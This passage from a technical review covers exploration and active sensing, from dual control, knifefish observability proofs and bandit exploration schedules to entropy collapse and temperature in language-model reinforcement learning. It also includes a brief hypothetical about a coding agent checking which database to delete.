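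The result can fail when actions change the quality of the measurements. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example with a single move. Before measuring, the controller's estimate has a variance of 2. If the sensor's noise always has a variance of 1, the measurement cuts the estimate's variance to about 0.67, whether the controller stays at position 0 or moves to position 2. If the noise instead grows with distance, with a variance of 1 + *x*² at position *x*, the measurement still cuts the estimate's variance to about 0.67 when the controller stays, but only to about 1.43 when it moves. The controller therefore learns more by staying.

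### Actions that steer and inform

The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* in 1960 for problems in which an input both steers a system and reveals something about it. Ordinary adaptive control learns from past observations. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that dual control also accounts for the future observations an action will produce.

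*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies one of the simplest cases. The controller chooses an input *u* and observes *uθ* plus noise, where *θ* is an unknown number, such as how strongly a machine responds to its control knob. If the estimate of *θ* and the noise both have a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate after one observation is 1/(1 + *u*²). An input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, so the controller learns nothing about *θ*. An input of 1 halves the variance, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

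Even this case is hard to solve exactly. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes optimal dual control as intractable in general. Wang and colleagues had to replace the bell-curve noise with a simpler approximation to prove that standard algorithms find the best policy.

Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control cannot affect the uncertainty of the estimate. Corva notes that Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" half, showing that certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions do affect that uncertainty. The "if" half still holds, so a controller whose actions cannot affect this uncertainty has no reason to explore.

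In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) show how badly the usual design can fail outside that case. They study systems in which the input multiplies the measurement, so with no input the sensor may return only noise. If the controller first estimates that the state is already at its target of 0, it applies no input. It then learns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0 and it never acts, even if the estimate is wrong.

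A small example of this kind shows what the controller should do instead. A cart starts at an unknown position, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It makes two moves, *u*₀ and *u*₁, and should finish at 0. Between the moves it gets one reading, equal to its starting position times *u*₀ plus noise with variance 1. The controller should minimize the squared distance from 0 at the end, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared moves.

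A controller that treats its estimate as true stays still twice, at an expected cost of 1. The best controller first moves about 1.09 in either direction, away from its best guess of where the target is. The reading then cuts the variance of its position from 1 to about 0.46, and the second move corrects for the first, for a total expected cost of about 0.73. The cost includes only distance and effort, with no reward for information, but the best controller still makes its first move mainly to find out where it is.

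Sattar and colleagues derive the general reason by working backwards from the end of the task. The cost of each move before the last has two terms: the cost that an ordinary LQG controller would minimise, and the uncertainty that will remain after the move, weighted by how much it will harm later control. The second term disappears for the last move because no later decision can use what the controller learns, so the ordinary LQG rule is optimal for that move.

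*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) finds a similar split for a machine that must run at its best setting without knowing which setting that is. The expected squared distance from the true best setting equals the squared distance from the estimated one, plus the variance of the estimate. In both cases, information matters because it improves performance on the task. *Robust exploration in linear quadratic* (2019) states that "there is no intrinsic value in reducing uncertainty".

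### A fish that cannot feel where it is

Sontag and colleagues model the knifefish in its tube with three equations. The fish's position relative to the tube is *x* and its velocity is *z*, so d*x*/d*t* = *z*. The fish pushes with a force *u*, and the water slows it in proportion to its speed. With the mass and the drag coefficient both set to 1, this gives d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *u*.

The third equation describes the sensor. The strength of the stimulus at one of the fish's receptors depends on where the fish is, so call it *s*(*x*). An *adaptive sensor* responds to change and stops responding to a constant stimulus, so the model sets its output *y* to the rate at which *s* changes. That rate is the slope of *s* at the fish's position, written γ(*x*), times the fish's velocity:

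*y* = γ(*x*)*z*

When the fish stops, *z* is 0 and so *y* is 0, wherever the fish is. Engineers often approximate a nonlinear system like this one as linear near the point where they want it to rest. That does not work here because the approximate output near rest depends only on the fish's velocity, not its position.

A more complex controller cannot solve this problem either, whatever its memory and whatever rule it uses to choose a push from that memory and the sensor's output. Suppose it can hold the fish at rest in the centre of the tube, at *x* = 0. The output there is 0, and the push must also be 0, or the fish would move. If the fish is instead at rest three centimetres away, with the same contents in the controller's memory, the output is again 0, so the controller again makes no push and the fish stays there. Every position is therefore a resting point, and no controller of this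 kind can return the fish to the centre from all nearby positions.

*An exact active sensing strategy for a class of bio-inspired systems* (Biswas, Sontag and Cowan, 2024) extends this proof to controllers that also use a clock. It shows too that measuring velocity separately does not help, because velocity is 0 at every resting point.

A moving fish is better off. It can use both the sensor's output and the rate at which that output is changing, which gives it two numbers for its two unknowns. While it coasts without pushing, these are enough to tell its state apart from other states close by if

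*z*²(2γ′(*x*)² − γ(*x*)γ″(*x*)) ≠ 0,

where γ′ is the slope of γ and γ″ is the slope of γ′. This is a condition for local *observability*, which means that the fish could work out its state from its inputs and measurements. The factor *z*² requires the fish to move. The other factor requires the surroundings to vary in a useful way. It is 0 when γ is constant, for example, because the stimulus then rises evenly along the tube and every place feels the same.

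If γ(*x*) = *x*, the stimulus is weakest at the centre and grows with the square of the distance. The output is *xz*, and while the fish coasts, the output changes at the rate *z*² − *xz*. The sum of the two is *z*², which gives the fish its speed. Dividing the output by the speed then gives its distance from the centre. The fish still cannot tell which side it is on, because a fish at *x* moving right and a fish at −*x* moving left get the same readings. A push reveals the side because it adds *xu* to the rate at which the output changes, and this term has opposite signs on the two sides.

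The main theorem of Sontag and colleagues is that a fish free to push as it likes can tell any two states apart, however distant, if and only if γ is not periodic. If γ repeats every five centimetres, a fish at one centimetre and a fish at six will always get identical readings if they start at the same speed and push in the same way. If γ does not repeat, γ or one of its derivatives must differ between any two positions, and some series of pushes will reveal the difference. (This part of the proof assumes that γ is smooth enough to equal its own power series.) The theorem shows that informative pushes exist, but not which ones work well in practice.

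Lamperski and colleagues write that a controller can stabilise the fish around a moving path for almost any stimulus, including a sine wave. The slope of a sine wave is periodic, so by the theorem this system is not observable, and the fish could never work out which of the identical crests it had started from. These statements can both be true because a moving fish only has to distinguish nearby positions to hold its place near one crest.

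### A small orbit in place of a resting point

Since the fish cannot settle at a chosen point, Biswas and colleagues use the same 2024 paper to design a controller that makes it swing back and forth around the point. They assume that γ(*x*) = *x* and that the fish also measures its velocity. The controller has two parts:

*u* = *a* cos *t* − *a* sin *t* − *k*(*xz*² − *a*³ sin *t* cos² *t*)

The first two terms produce a fixed rhythm that doesn't depend on the measurements. On their own, they make the fish swing a distance *a* to either side of some centre, but they don't put that centre in the right place. The last term is feedback. Multiplying the sensor's output, *xz*, by the velocity, *z*, gives *xz*², which has the same sign as *x* because a square is never negative. The controller compares *xz*² with its value on the correct path and pushes against the difference with strength *k*.

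A calculation shows why each of the two parts depends on the other. Suppose the fish has the right rhythm but swings around a centre that is off by a distance *C*. The feedback is then −*kCa*² cos² *t*, which averages −½*ka*²*C* over a cycle. This acts like a spring of stiffness ½*ka*² that pulls the centre back. If the fish stops swinging, *a* is 0 and there is no pull, however large *k* is.

In the researchers' example, *k* is 1 and *a* is 1/√2, so *ka*² is 0.5. A simulated fish whose position and velocity both start at 1 settles into a steady swing of about 0.71 to either side of the centre. The researchers prove that small deviations from this swing die out when *ka*² is at most about 0.43, slightly below the value in their example. A numerical calculation extends the stable range to about 3.2, which includes the example. At the best values in that range, a small deviation shrinks to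 about a fifth of its size every half-cycle.

Large deviations are less predictable. When the simulated fish starts with its position and velocity both at 2.5, whether it returns to the orbit or moves away for good depends on when in the rhythm it starts. Accuracy also trades off against sensing. A smaller swing keeps the fish closer to its target, but halving its size *a* cuts the stiffness to a quarter unless *k* becomes four times as large.

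The limit applies to machines with similar sensors. Mordad, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Event-Based Visual Servoing for Ground Robots*, mounted an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, on a small wheeled robot that moved along a line in front of a monitor. They displayed two patterns, chosen so that simple counts of the camera's signals gave the robot's velocity and the product of its position and velocity. The controller computed *xz*² directly from these two quantities and kept the robot swinging around its target without estimating the robot's position. The experiment shows that the remedy works outside a simulation, although it required specially designed patterns and a known model of the motor.

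### Is information the goal or only a means?

Lamperski and colleagues argue from this mathematics and the fish experiments that animals make sensing movements because their tasks require them, and that a theory of those movements needs no reward for information. Their cost function has two terms, distance from the goal and effort.

Other theories make information a goal in itself. An agent that follows *infotaxis* takes the action it expects to learn the most from, and relies on this to complete its task. *Active inference*, a theory of brains and behaviour, combines the task goal with the goal of gaining information. Its agents choose actions by a two-part score, which Corva sets out. Pragmatic value is how well the agent expects its observations to match its preferences, and epistemic value is how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty.

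The theories agree more often than this suggests. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that every action has the same epistemic value in a linear system with Gaussian noise. An active-inference agent in such a system therefore has no more reason to explore than an LQG controller does. It has a reason to explore when its actions can change how uncertain it will be, which is also the condition for dual control. Corva regards the two as the same discovery, made by two research communities about fifty years apart. Both kinds of theory can also explain why animals move more when their senses are poor, so such movement is weak evidence for either.

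An active-inference agent and a controller with only a task cost differ in how they treat information that no later decision will use. In Corva's single-move example with the sensor that gets worse with distance, staying still has an epistemic value of 0.55 nats, a unit of information, and moving has 0.17. An active-inference agent counts this difference in favour of staying, while a controller with only a task cost would ignore it because there is no later move for the information to improve. If an animal kept sensing when it had no decisions left to make, that would be evidence against a purely task-driven theory, although it would be hard to rule out that the animal had some later use for what it learned.

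Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, describe the disagreement more clearly by separating instrumental goals, which concern an outcome such as keeping one's balance, from epistemic goals, which concern knowledge. A rat that sweeps its whiskers over an object to learn its shape has an epistemic goal. A self-driving car that watches the lane markings to stay in its lane has an instrumental one. They stress that an animal or machine can reduce its uncertainty by sensing without having an epistemic goal. The knifefish that adjusted how much they swam to keep their sensory slip steady may therefore have done so only to stay in the tube.

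Lamperski and colleagues write in their abstract that active sensing "is not driven by sensory goals". In their discussion they make a weaker claim, allowing that an animal could search for information for its own sake and also make sensing movements for the sake of control. Their mathematics supports only the weaker claim, because they prove that a reward for information is unnecessary but do not show whether animals have one.

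Calculating exactly how much a piece of information will help a later task is usually intractable, so engineers often add a bonus for reducing uncertainty instead. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* takes this approach. Evolution could have produced a similar shortcut, in which case an animal would seek information as a goal even though information had only ever been useful for its tasks.

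### How far the argument reaches

The impossibility proof shows that the fish must move, but not why it moves in bursts. Biswas and colleagues' controller swings constantly, and they leave intermittent sensing to later work. The separate modes seen in animals need further explanation, such as saving effort.

A different problem does produce a burst. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller for an unstable system when the effect of its pushes, including their direction, may be unknown. The controller guards against the worst disturbances and the worst possible response. It adds a random element to its push until it has enough data, then acts on its estimate. In a simulation, it did nothing for the first three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile from where the system started. It then randomised its push for a single step and quickly learned the response.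 The switch follows from the task objective, with no threshold set by hand. But exploring once is enough here because the unknown never changes, whereas a fish's position keeps changing.

Lamperski and colleagues overstate their case when they also call sensing movements an "inescapable" consequence of controlling a task with biological sensors. In the cart example, probing is worthwhile only while the penalty on effort is small. If the penalty rises from 0.1 to more than about 0.41, the cart does best to stay where it is and accept the uncertainty. The proof about the fish is similarly limited, because it applies only to a fish that must settle on one exact point. A real fish only has to stay inside its shelter, and in perfectly still water it could rest there without moving. Currents push the fish about, which makes it less sure of its position but also gives its sensors something to respond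 to. The theorem does not determine how much movement the fish would have to add.

Different sensors can remove the need to explore. If the fish could measure its position directly, the simple rule *u* = −*x* would bring it to rest at the centre without exploring. Cellini, Boyacıoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation*, calculated what a small flying machine could learn from various sets of sensors. With sensors for its heading, its direction of travel and the apparent direction of the wind, it could work out the true wind direction only while turning. Adding sensors for airspeed and ground speed let it do so in straight flight. With another set, which had no airflow sensor, none of the manoeuvres they tried revealed the wind direction. Movement can sometimes replace a missing sensor, but not always. Engineers usually prefer to add the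 sensor. As Lamperski and colleagues observe, a self-driving car has cameras facing in every direction, while a human driver has to check the mirrors and look over one shoulder.

Part of this argument also applies to agents without adaptive sensors. Suppose two situations call for different actions, but an agent following its usual policy would observe the same things in both. Better memory or reasoning would not help it tell them apart, but a probe that gives different results in the two situations would. Even an agent with only a task goal should use the probe if choosing correctly would improve its task performance by more than probing would reduce it.

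The coding agent with two possible databases is often in this position, because the developer's request reads the same whichever one they meant. A read-only query might show which database is the right one. When the agent is unsure what the user wants, it may need to ask. Researchers study that case as an *assistance game*, in which a machine has to learn the goal from the person it is helping. Like the controllers of Sattar and colleagues, a coding agent that acts on its most likely guess may never get the evidence that would show the guess is wrong.

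Only agents with adaptive sensors need to keep moving. A fish's signal fades as soon as the fish stops, but a coding agent keeps the result of a query. The agent may need to check the server again if other people or programs can change it, but only because the earlier result can go out of date.

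## How do reinforcement-learning schedules spread exploration over time?

Unlike the fish and the cart in the last section, a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to learn which actions bring reward. After that, it can stop exploring as long as the rewards stay the same. The best-understood exploration schedules come from the bandit problem, where mathematicians can work out how much reward an agent loses by following each one.

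Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Each time the agent chooses a worse option, regret grows by that option's average shortfall, Δ. If the agent picks a worse option in a fixed share of rounds, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*. With a good schedule, regret grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the growth is purely logarithmic, a run of a million rounds has only one and a half times the regret of a run of 10,000.

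Suppose an agent has two options. Each reward is the option's average plus noise from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the better option's average is higher by 0.2. The noise is large compared with this gap, so if the agent tries each option once, the worse one comes out ahead about 44 per cent of the time. An agent that chose at random for 10,000 rounds would have an expected regret of 1,000.

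### Exploring first

An explore-then-commit agent tries each option *m* times, then takes the one with the higher average for all the remaining rounds. Its exploring does not fade but stops all at once. With two options, its regret is at most

*m*Δ + (*n* − 2*m*)Δ exp(−*m*Δ²/4).

The term *m*Δ is the reward lost by trying the worse option *m* times. The rest is the reward lost by keeping the worse option until the end, multiplied by an upper limit on the chance of picking it. For 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.2, the best *m* is about 461. Testing then loses 92 units of reward and the risk of a wrong choice adds at most 18, for a total of about 110. For a million rounds, the best *m* is about 921 and the total is about 204. A run a hundred times longer needs only twice as much testing because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as *m* grows.

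The formula is conservative. In an exact calculation for 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 94 when *m* is 461. It is about 324 when *m* is 50, because the agent picks the wrong option 16 per cent of the time, and about 400 when *m* is 2,000, nearly all of it from unnecessary trials.

The right *m* depends on the gap, which the agent does not know. If the gap were 1 instead of 0.2, trying each option 461 times would produce a regret of 461, while 32 trials of each would have kept it below about 36. The agent also has to know in advance how long the run will last. Garivier and colleagues proved that even with the best possible stopping rule, a single exploring phase leads to more regret in the long run than mixing exploration and exploitation throughout.

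### Exploring at random in every round

An ε-greedy agent doesn't need to know the gap between the options or the length of the run. With ε fixed at 0.1 and two options, it picks the worse one in at least about 5 per cent of rounds, however much it has learned. It therefore loses at least about 0.01 of reward per round on average, or 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million. This is close to what exploring first loses over the shorter run, but about fifty times what it loses over the longer one, because the ε-greedy agent keeps exploring at the same rate.

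The usual remedy is to reduce ε over time. Suppose the agent chooses at random for the first 200 rounds, then sets ε to 200/*t* in round *t*. It does most of its exploring early but never stops entirely. It explores in about a tenth of rounds by round 2,000 and in one round in 5,000 by round 1,000,000. Random choices reduce its total reward by about 98 over 10,000 rounds and about 190 over a million.

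A faster decay can be worse than none. If ε starts at 1 and halves every 100 rounds, the agent makes only about 145 random choices, even in an endless run. If the better option does badly in its share of those choices, the agent may settle permanently on the worse one. The safe rate of decay depends on the gap, since smaller gaps take more trials to detect. A decaying ε therefore brings back the problem of choosing *m*.

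### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods avoid this problem by letting the results determine how much the agent explores. In each round, the agent gives every option a score and picks the highest. One version scores option *i* as

average reward from *i* so far + √(4 log *n* / *T*ᵢ),

where *T*ᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried *i*. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It comes from the more general form √(2 log(1/δ)/*T*ᵢ), where δ is roughly the chance that an option's true average is higher than its score. Setting δ to 1/*n*² gives the version above. An option can therefore win because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it.

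An option's bonus shrinks each time it is tried, so a poor option soon becomes less attractive to the agent. Suppose the averages in the example always match their true values. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent then picks the worse option about 213 times in the first 1,000 but only about 97 times in the last 5,000. It picks that option about 535 times in total, for a regret of about 107. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 257. The proven limits for this version are much looser, at about 737 for 10,000 rounds and 1,106 for a million, but they hold even if the agent knows nothing about the gap. If the gap were 1, the same formula would have the agent try the worse option only about 33 times in 10,000 rounds.

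*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, uses chance more selectively than ε-greedy. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each option's true average. In each round, it draws one value at random from every distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It explores when the distributions overlap. Suppose the agent started with no information about two options, has tried each 100 times, and has found averages that differ by 0.2. It now picks the worse one about 8 per cent of the time. After 1,000 trials of each with the same difference, it does so about four times in a million.

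With a suitable starting distribution and bell-curve noise, Thompson sampling achieves the lowest long-run growth in regret that any strategy can guarantee. But if the starting distribution makes the agent almost certain that a good option is poor, the agent may never try that option often enough to find out otherwise.

In UCB and Thompson sampling, the agent does the same calculation in every round and has no separate explore mode. It still explores most near the start, because it knows least then.

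### When the rewards change

An agent that explores less as it learns may be slow to notice when the rewards change. In the second half of the million-round run, the UCB agent tries the worse option about 37 times, or once every 13,500 rounds. If that option became the better one, the agent could take thousands of rounds to notice. No schedule avoids this problem entirely. Mathematicians have proved that, with two options, any agent whose regret grows only like log *n* when rewards are fixed has regret that grows at least as fast as *n*/log *n* on some problem where the rewards change at most twice. To notice changes quickly, the agent has to keep trying options that seem worse, even though those trials usually reveal nothing new.

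A fixed ε-greedy agent keeps trying every option, but if it averages all past rewards, thousands of old results can hide a recent change. Agents in changing environments therefore also need a way to give old rewards less weight or discard them.

*Sliding-window UCB* calculates its averages and bonuses from only the most recent rounds, such as the last few hundred. When the agent stops choosing an option, that option's old trials drop out of the window. Its count *T*ᵢ falls and its bonus rises until the agent tries it again. A similar method keeps all the results but gives older ones less weight.

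Lamperski and colleagues simulate an agent that uses sliding-window UCB. It tries several options at first and settles on the second, which gives the highest reward. When the rewards change at round 200, the agent explores again and settles on the third option, which is now the best. The researchers say that the change increases uncertainty and so triggers the new exploring. But sliding-window UCB can produce what looks like a switch between modes without any threshold or trigger. It scores the options by the same formula in every round, and the agent explores again because the second option's recent average has fallen. Distinct periods of behaviour therefore don't require distinct modes, as the simulated card players in the section on animals also show.

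The window's length is hard to choose. A short window lets the agent notice changes quickly but makes it keep relearning things that have not changed. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) describes the resulting loss in terms of *dynamic regret*, which is how much less reward the agent earns than one that always picks the best option of the moment. For methods with a fixed window, a fixed rate of forgetting or restarts at fixed intervals, the best known upper limit on dynamic regret grows like *L*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds and *L* is the number of stretches in which the rewards stay the same. The best achievable growth is √(*LT*). If the rewards change seven times in a million rounds, which gives eight stretches, these formulas give 20,000 and about 2,800, leaving out constants and logarithms.

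Wei and Luo reach the lower figure, up to logarithmic factors, without telling the agent how often or how much the rewards will change. Their method, MASTER, runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm such as UCB. It divides the run into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In a block of 1,024 rounds, one copy covers the whole block and shorter copies start at random points within it. On average, about two copies last 256 rounds and about sixteen last four. Whenever several copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the action and the others pause.

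The new copies are meant to detect options that have improved. A copy that has run for a long time rarely tries an option that used to be poor, so it will probably miss when that option becomes the best. A new copy has no record of the past, so it tries everything. Copies that run briefly can detect large changes quickly, while those that run longer can detect small changes.

MASTER then runs two tests for changes in the rewards. Each copy calculates an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, as UCB does. If the rewards have not changed, no copy should earn much more than the lowest of these estimates so far. If one does, some option has probably improved, so MASTER discards what it has learned and restarts. It also restarts if the rewards fall too far short of the estimates, which suggests that a favoured option has become worse. In Pîslar and colleagues' terms, the short copies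 have a blind trigger, because they start at random, and the restarts have an informed one.

The guarantee concerns very long runs. With the constants in the proof, neither test could detect a change in a run of a million rounds. If the permitted chance of error is one in a million, a copy would have to beat the lowest estimate by more than 40 to trigger a restart, and the average shortfall in the other test would have to exceed 14, but all rewards lie between 0 and 1. MASTER would still start afresh at each new block and run its short copies, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of the rewards. A practical version needs much smaller margins, which the proof does not cover.

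Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem of drift by observing more. Advertisements for gym memberships do better in January than in July, which looks like drift to an agent that does not know the date. If the designer supplies the date, the agent can learn a stable yearly pattern.

### Exploring while a language model is trained

During reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. There are far too many possible answers to track how often the model has tried each one. The model explores by picking each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random according to its probabilities. If those probabilities become too concentrated on a few tokens, the answers are nearly all alike and training has little to compare.

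Reinforcement learning often reduces a model's exploration early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a loop in which training reinforces winning answers, the model's probabilities concentrate on them, and the model explores less. In one run, the entropy of a search agent's next-token probabilities fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier research that traces changes in entropy to how tightly training limits each update, how often it reuses old answers and how varied the training problems are.

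Training should reduce entropy somewhat. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy with no randomness can be optimal in the end, but training needs varied attempts to find it. UCB also ends up choosing the same option nearly every time, but it keeps trying each alternative until it has evidence that the alternative is worse. A language model can stop producing an alternative just because it found another answer that worked first.

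The simplest control is the sampling *temperature*, τ. The model gives each possible token a score *z* and picks it with probability proportional to exp(*z*/τ). If two tokens have chances of 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, these become 75 and 25 per cent at a temperature of 2, and about 99 and 1 per cent at 0.5. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes temperature, which changes how the model samples its answers, from an *entropy bonus*, which changes what training rewards by adding a term for keeping the probabilities spread out.

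*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) compares the two controls in self-consistency training, where the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Raising the temperature did not prevent collapse. With training at a temperature of 1, it took 950 steps for the model to put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on one answer. At 1.2 it took 300 steps, and at 2 only 100, with the probabilities measured at a temperature of 1 each time. An entropy bonus changed the final result. When there are *k* possible answers, the bonus has weight *c*, and the majority vote is over a large number of samples, the leading answer settles at a probability of

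e^(1/*c*) / (e^(1/*c*) + *k* − 1).

With ten possible answers, this is about 94 per cent for a weight of 0.2 and about 45 per cent for a weight of 0.5. The bonus keeps the agent trying the alternatives, but it does so permanently and regardless of whether they are good or bad.

That becomes a serious problem in long answers. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) finds that a small bonus barely increases exploration, while a large one makes training unstable. In one run with a weight of 0.05, the bonus pushed the model towards choosing all tokens with equal probability, which produces nonsense. The paper attributes this to the large number of tokens with almost no chance of being right. The bonus rewards the model for raising the probability of each one, and these small errors add up over a long answer.

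Exploring matters more at some points in an answer than at others. *R^3* (2026) cites evidence that a small set of high-entropy "forking tokens", where the reasoning could go in different directions, mostly determines how varied the reasoning is. The survey therefore favours controlling entropy token by token instead of over a whole answer. It also notes that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

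*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) argues for exploring early in each answer and exploiting later, a form of explore-then-commit. A high temperature at the start would let the model try different approaches, and a low one later would help it carry out the chosen approach without careless errors. In measurements of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a multiple-choice test, average entropy fell as the answer got longer. The paper presents its theoretical explanation for this fall as a hypothesis.

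Developers can also restore exploration after it has collapsed. In *Internalize the Temperature* (2026), a model's entropy fell sharply early in training, and its reward then improved much more slowly. The researchers "reheated" the model by training it toward a more spread-out distribution, then continued reinforcement learning. The model reached a higher reward than one trained without this step. Raising only the sampling temperature also helped on nearly all the benchmarks, but less. Reheating resembles one of MASTER's restarts, except that the model keeps most of what it has learned.

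This benefit from a higher temperature seems to conflict with the result for self-consistency training. A difference in rewards probably explains this. When the reward is for correct answers, more varied sampling can produce a correct answer that the model would otherwise have missed, and training then reinforces it. Self-consistency training instead rewards agreement with the majority, so an unusual answer gets no reward even if it is right.

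### Exploring in training and exploring in use

All these methods of training a language model vary its behaviour across many attempts to find which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent in use has to gather information about one particular server or user, often in a single attempt. Entropy measures the variety across training attempts, but it can be misleading about how an agent explores in use.

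If the coding agent from the earlier example always lists its two databases and checks their recent activity before deleting anything, its choice of first action has zero entropy, even though it gathers information every time. If it instead deletes one of the two at random, its choice has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for two options, but it has learned nothing before acting. Raising the agent's temperature would make it less predictable without making it more careful.

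Random deletions would still be useful on a simulated server, because each wrong one would earn no reward and training over many attempts would make wrong deletions less likely. On the developer's real server, the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so a wrong deletion can't train it, and it can use only what it reads during the session.

Exploration during training can affect whether an agent investigates once deployed, because training can reinforce a habit of checking first only if the model sometimes checks. Even then, training will do little to reinforce the habit if the most obvious database is nearly always the right one in the training tasks, because an agent that guesses will earn almost as much reward as one that checks.

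## Does switching work better than exploring a little all the time?

Switching works better in some settings and worse in others. Switching repeatedly beat constant exploring in simulations of a fish and a moth, and in several Atari games. But two proofs seem to favour constant exploring. In a simple bandit problem, an agent that explores once and then commits has about twice the regret of one that mixes exploring and exploiting throughout. When a controller has to learn how a linear system responds, adding random noise at every step does nearly as well as any method can. These problems differ in whether uncertainty grows back after exploring and in how much the agent loses by exploring, and those differences explain most of the conflict.

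### Constant noise and bursts in a simulated fish

Biswas and colleagues simulated a knifefish to find out why an animal might explore in bursts. The fish has to stay at position 0 while random disturbances push it around. Its adaptive sensor gives a reading of (3*x* + 5)*v* plus noise, where *x* is its position and *v* its velocity, so the fish gets only noise when it stops moving.

The controller estimates position and velocity with an *extended Kalman filter*. An ordinary Kalman filter needs a sensor whose reading changes in proportion to the state, so the extended version approximates the sensor that way near the current estimate. The filter also gives a variance for each estimate, and the controller adds the two variances to get a single measure of uncertainty.

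The controller always pushes the fish back towards 0, in proportion to the estimated position and velocity. It can also explore by adding random pushes, and the researchers compared three versions. With zero excitation, it adds none. With *persistent excitation*, a common method in adaptive control, it adds them all the time. With *triggered excitation*, it adds them in bursts that start when uncertainty rises to an upper threshold and stop when it falls to a lower one, like the simulated moth's exploring. In the paper's example run, the thresholds were 0.006 and 0.0048, and the controller explored about 61 per cent of the time.

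A good controller keeps the long-run average of *x*² + *ru*² low, where *u* is the total push and *r* is the weight given to effort. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the best controller for this problem, so the researchers compared the three rules of thumb by simulation.

Without exploring, the fish held its position poorly. For persistent excitation, the researchers tried 30 strengths of noise with 100 simulations each. Weak noise left the controller's estimate of the fish's position uncertain, and strong noise knocked the fish off its target. The strength with the lowest error gave a typical error of about 0.071 and a typical push of about 10. The researchers kept this strength for triggered excitation and tried a grid of threshold pairs, with 300 simulations each. With well-chosen thresholds, the fish had a lower error than under the best persistent noise, with much less effort.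 In the example runs, the errors were similar and the main gain was lower effort.

This comparison favours switching. Persistent excitation is the extreme case of triggered excitation, with thresholds so low that exploring never stops, so a wide enough search over thresholds should find a setting that does at least about as well. The researchers also chose the persistent noise to minimise error alone, although they scored the methods on effort too. Error changes little near its minimum, so slightly weaker constant noise would have saved some effort with little added error. They also tested only one kind of constant exploring, random noise of fixed strength. Noise that grew smoothly with uncertainty might have done better.

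A simpler calculation suggests that exploring in bursts does not save effort by itself. Suppose disturbances raise the variance *P* of an estimate by 1 every second, and exploring with strength *E* lowers it at a rate of *EP*². (A Kalman filter follows this equation when it tracks a position that drifts at random.) Constant exploring with a strength of 1 holds *P* at 1 and uses one unit of effort a second. A controller could instead let *P* climb from 0.5 to 1.5, which takes one second, and then bring it back down with a very short, strong burst. The average variance is still 1, but the bursts use about 1.33 units of effort a second. They use more because a unit of effort removes less variance when *P* is low, and each burst continues until *P* falls to 0.5.

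The benefit in the fish simulation must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. One likely source is that random pushes vary in how informative they are, so a trigger can end a burst early when the uncertainty has already fallen and prolong it when it has not. But a controller that smoothly adjusted its noise to its uncertainty would have the same advantage without two modes.

A trigger also depends on the filter's measure of uncertainty. An extended Kalman filter can compute a low uncertainty for a wrong estimate, and then the controller won't explore when it needs to. The thresholds suit only a certain quality of sensor. When the researchers made the sensor noisier without changing the thresholds, the bursts became more frequent and the distribution of the fish's velocities approached a single bell curve, as it does under constant exploring.

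### Switching in Atari games

Pîslar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of switching in reinforcement learning. They trained each version of their agent three times on each of seven Atari games, five of them known to be hard to explore, for two billion frames each time. All versions used the same learning algorithm, which estimates the *value* of a situation, the total future reward the agent can expect from it. In exploit mode, the agent took the action with the highest estimated value. In explore mode, it acted at random or looked for situations unlike those it had seen before.

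The researchers compared four time scales for exploring: single steps (with a 1 per cent chance of exploring at each), stretches within a game, whole games and all of training. Switching within a game gave the highest average score across the seven games for both kinds of explore mode.

Whether or not it saves effort, exploring for several steps in a row can take an agent to places that single exploratory steps can't. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of exploring at each step has one chance in 10²⁰ of exploring for ten particular steps in a row. If reaching a new room takes ten unusual moves, that agent will almost never find it, however long it trains. A period of ten exploratory steps at least gives it a chance.

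The researchers also compared blind triggers, which ignore the agent's situation, with informed ones. Their main informed trigger, *value promise discrepancy*, compares what the agent expected *k* steps ago with what has happened since:

*D* = |*V*(then) − rewards received since − γ^*k* *V*(now)|

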